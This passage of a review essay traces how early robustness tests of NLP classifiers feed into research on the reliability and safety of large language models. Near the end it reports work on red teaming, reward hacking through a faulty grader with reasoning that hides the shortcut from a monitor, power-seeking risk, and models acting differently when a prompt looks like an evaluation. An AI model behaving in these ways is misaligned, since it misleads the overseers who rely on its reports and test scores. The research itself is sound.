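In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same prompt with "not", and checked which of two answers each model assigned the higher probability. The models were right on 92 to 97 percent of the positive prompts but only 45 to 58 percent of the negated ones, about what guessing would achieve.

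But adding the negation did move the probabilities in the right direction in at least 95 percent of the pairs, just not far enough. Stopping the later layers of the network from drawing on earlier words in the prompt raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5 to 67.8 percent. So part of the failure comes from later layers that favor words associated with "amphibian" and override a correct computation. The 67.8 percent figure is slightly inflated because it comes from the best of many possible cutoff layers. The experiment also covers only small models that had to answer immediately.

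### Scores on HANS, Adversarial NLI and contrast sets

The most recent HANS score for a well-known commercial model comes from *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, June 2025). GPT-4o scored 82 percent without any examples in the prompt, compared with 52 percent for BERT and an earlier published 75 percent for GPT-3.5. In 2019, linguists averaged 97 percent on the test and crowd workers 76 percent. When the researchers added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87 percent, but its MultiNLI score fell from 91 to 75 percent. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences and made the model answer "not entailed" more often, which happens to help on HANS.

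Adversarial NLI has newer results. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested these models in November 2026. Accuracy in percent:

| Model | MultiNLI | Adversarial NLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 56.1 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 |
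| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 77.9 |

Only Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering, and its scores come from at most 400 items per task, so its lead on Adversarial NLI is uncertain. The test was close to impossible for GPT-3, but it clearly no longer is for newer models.

In the MultiNLI column, a fine-tuned model from 2019 beats several of the newest models. Fine-tuning teaches a model how MultiNLI's annotators used the labels, and a prompted model doesn't get this training. In *Lost in Inference*, researchers read 40 of the MultiNLI answers that were marked wrong for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and every one involved some ambiguity. In one case, 31 of 100 people had chosen the model's answer. The prompt also affects the score. GPT-4o scored almost ten points higher in the 2025 study than in this one.

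Smaller open models still struggle with data written to fool older ones. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested Gemma 3 27B on Bartolo and colleagues' adversarial reading questions. Its F1 was 55.6 without examples and 68.5 with 48 short ones in the prompt. People had scored between 73.7 and 78.5 on these questions. The large gain from examples suggests that answer format caused part of the initial shortfall. On the third round of Adversarial NLI, the same model's F1, averaged over the three labels, rose from 60.0 to 66.8.

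PAWS shows the clearest progress. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama 3 did not seem to have trouble with the reordered questions in PAWS. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the best model fine-tuned on Quora pairs had scored only 50.9 percent. The contrast fits the view that fine-tuning on a dataset with a shortcut causes much of the problem.

For the original contrast sets, there appear to be no published consistency scores for any frontier model, and HANS appears to have none for the leading models of 2026. The closest substitutes are new tests built on similar ideas:

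- *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) scores models on whole families of reformulated logic questions. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9 percent of the base questions correctly but was consistent on only 86.6 percent of the families. GPT-5.4-mini had the same accuracy and a consistency of 60.3 percent, which rose to 85.4 percent with reasoning turned on.
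- *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests whether models follow a sentence's structure when the result is implausible. At the third level of complexity, DeepSeek without reasoning answered 81.7 percent of the easy questions about plausible sentences and 54.2 percent of those about implausible ones. With reasoning, the figures were 87.1 and 83.4, but a large gap remained on harder questions.
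- *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) resembles AddSent, with whole paragraphs in place of single sentences. Four misleading paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 by 14 points.

### Test questions in the training data

Anyone can download these old test sets, so a model trained on web text may have seen the questions with their answers, and a high score could reflect memorization. This is a particular concern for HANS, because BERT scored almost 100 percent on it after training on sentences from the same templates. GPT-4o's score of 82 percent suggests that it had not learned the templates as thoroughly.

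When researchers have the training data, they can search it for the test items. The *Lost in Inference* team trained two Llama-style models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and calculated what share of each test item consisted of eight-token sequences that also occurred in the training text. They then compared accuracy on the full test set with accuracy on the items that had little or no overlap:

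estimated gain = accuracy on all items − accuracy on clean items.

If a model scores 88 percent overall and 87 percent on the clean items, contamination may have added one point. This comparison showed virtually no gain on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS. Almost every Adversarial NLI item had some overlap, so the strictest definition of "clean" left too few items for a reliable comparison.

This is good evidence about those two models, but neither is the released Llama 3.1, which had far more training. The result also depends on how one counts overlap. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), which compares several methods on 13 benchmarks, notes that a measure based on eight-token matches counts a copied nine-token passage twice. Exact-match searches also miss paraphrased or reformatted copies.

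An overlap may also mean only that the training text included the test's source material. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the training text of an earlier OLMo model and expected OLMo 3 to share most of it. They found the premises, which come from Wikipedia, for 72 percent of first-round Adversarial NLI items, but at most 4 percent of the long hypotheses. A model cannot memorize an item's answer from the premise alone, because the answer also depends on the hypothesis.

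When a model's training data is secret, a tester can check whether it memorized a test set by hiding a word in an example and asking the model to restore it. In the first version of one such check, Qwen3.8-27B restored 43 to 70 percent of the hidden words in sentence-pair tasks, but many of the hidden words also appeared in the other sentence of the pair. With those excluded, the rate fell to between 23 and 35 percent and was about the same for MultiNLI as for Adversarial NLI.

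#### New questions in the old style

Their best test doesn't require knowing what text a model was trained on. They wanted to explain why models still label many MultiNLI pairs correctly after a program deletes every noun. To compare models, they calculated the share of above-chance accuracy that remains after the deletion. With three labels, a model whose accuracy falls from 90 to 70 percent keeps (70 − 33.3) / (90 − 33.3) ≈ 65 percent. Every system that answered without reasoning kept 36 to 72 percent on MultiNLI but only 14 to 29 percent on Adversarial NLI.

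If memorization explained the advantage, it should disappear on new questions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore took sentences that appeared on Wikipedia after September 1, 2026 and had two language models write hypotheses for them. Some hypotheses followed MultiNLI's instructions, and others avoided known clues such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels. With nouns deleted, all eight language models tested kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items (50 to 75 percent) than on the items written to avoid clues (37 to 57 percent). When the program instead left only nouns and verbs, deleting words such as "not", all seven models tested this way kept more of their accuracy on the items written to avoid clues.

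None of the models could have been trained on these items, so annotation artifacts are a better explanation than memorization. However, the two sets differ in other ways, such as hypothesis length, and most items had only one human label. The models scored 93 to 98 percent on the intact items without clues, so they can draw such inferences when no shortcut is available. These items were fairly easy, though, because the researchers kept only those on which the volunteers agreed with the intended label.

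Some doubt remains about the commercial models' results on MultiNLI itself. On the new MultiNLI-style items, these models lost less accuracy when the hypothesis alone was enough to predict the label. On the original MultiNLI items, GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern and most of the others showed no clear difference. The models may be using clues that the simple hypothesis-only classifier misses, such as word overlap, or may have memorized some of the original test.

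## From brittle classifiers to the reliability of large language models

Researchers who study the reliability of large language models ask many of the same questions as the people who tested NLI and SQuAD systems. Some of the newer work clearly grew out of the older work, since it shares authors, cites the earlier papers or reuses their tests, while other work only resembles it.

### Robustness as a standard score

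*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), known as HELM, is the clearest example of this earlier work's influence. It evaluates 30 language models on 16 core tasks and scores robustness and fairness, among other things, as well as accuracy. To explain why they include robustness, Liang and colleagues cite CheckList, Belinkov and Bisk's misspellings, and the distracting sentences that Percy Liang and Robin Jia had devised for SQuAD five years earlier.

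A program makes several mild changes to each input, such as misspellings and different capitalization, and the model gets the score of its worst answer:

robustness = (1/N) · Σᵢ minₜ s(f(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ),

where t is one of the changes and s scores the model's answer against the gold label yᵢ. A model that answers three versions of a question correctly and a fourth wrongly gets no credit for that question. On questions about stories, one model with 530 billion parameters fell from 72.6 to 38.9 percent. Accuracy and robustness were strongly correlated across models, but the scoring partly guarantees this, since a model can't do better on the worst version than on an average one.

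These changes can reveal only oversensitivity. To test for overstability, Liang and colleagues reused the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues, which were available for only two of their tasks (BoolQ and the IMDb film reviews). They did not search for the most harmful edit, because that needs too many queries, or use human adversaries, whom they considered very relevant but hard to use at that scale. HELM therefore tests mostly for oversensitivity, which a program can check easily.

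### Changing the layout of a prompt

A prompted model can also be sensitive to the prompt's formatting. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested this with what is in effect CheckList's invariance test. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats by varying capital letters, spacing, the numbering of options and the punctuation after labels such as "Passage". They defined a model's spread on a task as its accuracy with the best format minus its accuracy with the worst.

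With ten formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for Llama 2 13B. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats. Adding formats can widen a spread but not narrow it, so GPT-3.5 was steadier than the similar medians suggest. Formats also affected comparisons between models. When Llama 2 13B or 70B led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14 percent chance that the other model led by at least two points in another format.

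Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, accuracy on MMLU's exam questions varied by 18 to 29 points for three small open models. GPT-4o scored 78.6 percent with "@" and 33.0 percent with "?". But its average was 69.3 percent with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. A score that close to guessing may mean that GPT-4o often failed to answer in the expected form, rather than that it lost its knowledge of the subjects.

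#### Whether the scoring is at fault

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring of this kind. A program may look for an exact phrase, or compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the allowed answers, as Sclar and colleagues did. On the school science questions in ARC, the accuracy of a Gemma 2 model ranged from 25 to 90 percent over 12 prompt templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues give the new range as 17 points, but a standard deviation that small over 12 templates allows a range of only about two, so they probably meant 1.7.)

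This is strong evidence that average accuracy is steadier than earlier studies implied, but weaker evidence about individual answers. When people judged the answers to a sample of questions, only 73 percent of the questions were answered correctly under all 12 templates or incorrectly under all 12. For graduate-level science questions, the share was 52 percent. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates hardly affect correctness, but a user who asks one question may care less about a stable average than about whether rewording the question would change the answer.

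*Brittlebench* measures how much individual answers change. One of its makers, Adina Williams, also worked on MultiNLI and Adversarial NLI, and the paper cites Gururangan and colleagues on artifacts. Let pᵢ be the share of versions of question i that a model gets right, and p̄ its average over all questions. The total variance of right and wrong answers splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

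The first part reflects some questions being harder than others. The second is above zero only if the model gets some versions of a question right and others wrong. The model's brittleness is the second part's share of the total. Suppose a model always gets 70 of 100 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 10 right half the time. Its average is 0.75, so the total is 0.1875. The second part is 0.025, so its brittleness is 13 percent.

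For some models, brittleness reaches one half. That sounds alarming, but a nearly perfect model can get there with very few unstable answers. If it always gets 98 questions right and gets the other two right half the time, its brittleness is 51 percent. The drops in accuracy are easier to interpret. Each figure is the loss from the most harmful change of that type, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

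| Model | Typos and spacing | Characters around the prompt | Added personas or explanations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models are much less sensitive than the smallest Llama to stray characters around a prompt, but not much less sensitive to typos. A single type of change altered the ranking of the models in 63 percent of cases.

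According to the studies that *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) reviews, training models to follow instructions raises average scores but leaves most of the sensitivity in place.

#### Larger changes

Some newer tests change the problem's presentation much more. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), 13 kinds of change to competition mathematics problems lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3 percent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8 percent. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 percent, about as much as some small open models. But Golsefid (2026) points out in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* that the changes include ciphers and reversed text. A model can therefore fail because it can't decode the problem.

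Golsefid names CheckList and HELM as forerunners and criticizes CheckList's tests for using only one strength of change. Golsefid increases the strength in five steps and records a "collapse point", the first step at which accuracy falls below 80 percent of its original value. A model that starts at 95 percent accuracy reaches its collapse point when its accuracy falls below 76 percent.

Of the four models tested, the stronger ones coped well with rewording, typos and formatting, but all four did very badly when contradictory instructions followed the problem. This may not always be an error, because the most forceful instructions use phrases such as "you must" and "override", and a user who writes them may want the model to obey. The models also did poorly on questions with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out that the premise was impossible. CheckList's invariance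 tests could not have found this second fault, because they check that the answer stays the same, and here the model should refuse the question.

### Old complaints about evaluation

In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and sorted the complaints they found about evaluation into 22 kinds. They argue that many recent criticisms of language model benchmarks repeat earlier NLP debates, for example about whether a test measures the intended skill and whether leaderboards mislead.

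They also worry that the field is forgetting some of these debates. None of the 80 papers from 2022 to 2024 in their collection deals with artifacts, and neither of the two conference checklists they examined includes a question about them. The checklists are good evidence of neglect, but the count is not, because it must partly reflect which papers the review included. Balepur and colleagues' choices-only tests from 2024, for example, are research on artifacts.

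Other surveys do make the connection. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) discusses clues in NLI hypotheses and the order of answer options together, as two features of a benchmark that a model can exploit.

Research on "consistency" in language models resembles earlier robustness testing. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the term has no agreed definition. One common version requires f(X) = f(Y) whenever X and Y mean the same, which is an invariance test. Another requires opposite answers to texts with opposite meanings, which is close to a contrast set. The paper's main text cites neither CheckList nor contrast sets. The idea could have spread through other papers, but it is also simple enough for several groups to have thought of it independently.

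### From fooling classifiers to red teaming

The move of adversarial data collection into AI safety is well documented. Emily Dinan and Jason Weston helped create Adversarial NLI. In the same year, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, including Weston, 2019) used a similar cycle. Crowd workers tried to write offensive messages that a classifier would label safe, and the researchers retrained the classifier on the messages that fooled it, then repeated the process.

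Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) extended this to chatbots in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*. Workers tried to draw unsafe replies from a chatbot in conversation, and the researchers used the conversations to train safety classifiers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected 38,961 such attempts against language models of several sizes for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Red teaming, a term from military and security exercises, means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do.

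At the time, Liang and colleagues mentioned Adversarial NLI, Bartolo and colleagues' reading questions, Dynabench and red teaming in a single sentence, as parts of one line of work. But the definition of failure changed as this work developed. In Adversarial NLI, a model fails if its label differs from one that other people have confirmed. Whether a chatbot's reply is harmful is a matter of degree, and careful reviewers will disagree about it more often than about a label.

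### Seeking very low failure rates

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted to prepare for uses of AI in which one failure could be catastrophic. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, they used injuries in stories as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model proposed continuations of a story, and a classifier had to reject any that described an injury.

Contractors looked for injurious text that the classifier would accept, sometimes with the help of a tool, and the researchers trained the classifier on these examples. The average time to find a new failure then rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifier did as well as before on ordinary text. This was progress, but a person could still find a failure in less than an hour on average.

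Search time also can't show how often a system fails in use. Random tests can, but they need large samples. If a system fails once in 100,000 inputs, it has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300,000 random inputs without a failure, since (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, a tester therefore needs about 300,000 successes in a row. Even then, the result is weak evidence of how the system will perform under attack, because attackers don't choose inputs at random.

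### Bowman's appeal to NLP researchers

By 2021, people worried about long-term risks from AI were paying increasing attention to language models, especially after GPT-3. Bowman's paper on underclaiming noted that these people had had "little interaction" with NLP researchers. Bowman urged NLP researchers who want their careers to do good to take the risks seriously, since even a small chance of a global catastrophe "warrants a dramatic response". If the concerns were valid, Bowman argued, the field should put interpretability, control and evaluation ahead of making models larger. If they were mistaken, NLP researchers were well placed to explain why, which could redirect a great deal of money and prevent unnecessary regulation.

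One risk Bowman outlined resembles the problem of shortcuts. A system might learn a slightly wrong version of its objective, behave well in familiar situations and fail in new ones. An NLI classifier that fails this way produces a wrong label, but a highly capable system could do serious damage. Bowman also described the possibility that systems would seek power as a means to almost any goal, a risk with no counterpart in the early robustness tests. Bowman considered none of these arguments conclusive.

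The acknowledgments show that NLP and alignment researchers already had some contact. Bowman thanks the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Rohin Shah, along with contributors to the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. The acknowledgments also name Robin Jia and Tal Linzen, two of the NLP researchers whose work the paper discusses. Bowman later moved to Anthropic to work on alignment.

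### Training on the test, then and now

In the early work, BiDAF learned to ignore distracting sentences at the end of a paragraph but still failed when they came at the start. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a close parallel when they tried to reduce misbehavior in older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas generalized better, although this training looked less like the test. The parallel doesn't show that the early work influenced the later study, since anyone who trains on one test and checks another can run into this problem.

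Shortcuts can now also come from the way a model is rewarded. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, trained small models on mathematics problems with a faulty grader that accepted any answer divisible by five. They also gave models the answer as a hint. They counted a response as a shortcut if its answer passed with the hint or fault in place but failed without it. This resembles Niven and Kao's test of arguments, in which BERT's success disappeared once the clues no longer worked.

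But these models also write out reasoning that makes the answer look properly derived, and GPT-4o often failed to identify the shortcuts when it read that reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how early a model settles on its answer by stopping the reasoning at various points and checking how concentrated the model's probabilities were for the next part of the answer. Models that took a shortcut tended to settle on an answer sooner. However, a model may also do so because a question is easy, and the mathematics experiments used only hard questions.

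### Where the likeness ends

The early tests measured mistakes in tasks with a fixed answer. An agent that books travel or edits files can do its job acceptably in many ways, so a tester can't simply compare its output with a gold label. Liang and colleagues had a mild version of this problem with long generated texts, because it is hard to specify how the ideal output should change when the input is misspelled. They therefore measured robustness to misspellings only for classification, question answering and search.

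An agent's actions also affect the inputs it gets next, whereas an answer to one SQuAD question doesn't affect the next question. An agent with an independent 95 percent chance of success at each step of a 20-step task will complete the task only about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36) if it can't correct its mistakes. Real agents can often correct them, but some actions, such as deleting a file or sending a message, are hard to undo.

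All of the early tests also assume that a system treats a test input as it would treat the same input from a user. Test inputs have long been recognizable; BERT, for example, could usually tell edited film reviews from original ones. But a sentiment classifier had nothing to gain from treating them differently. A language model trained on text about AI evaluations might behave better when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Its score would then measure its behavior under test, which could differ from its behavior in use, and more prompts of the same kind would not reveal the difference.
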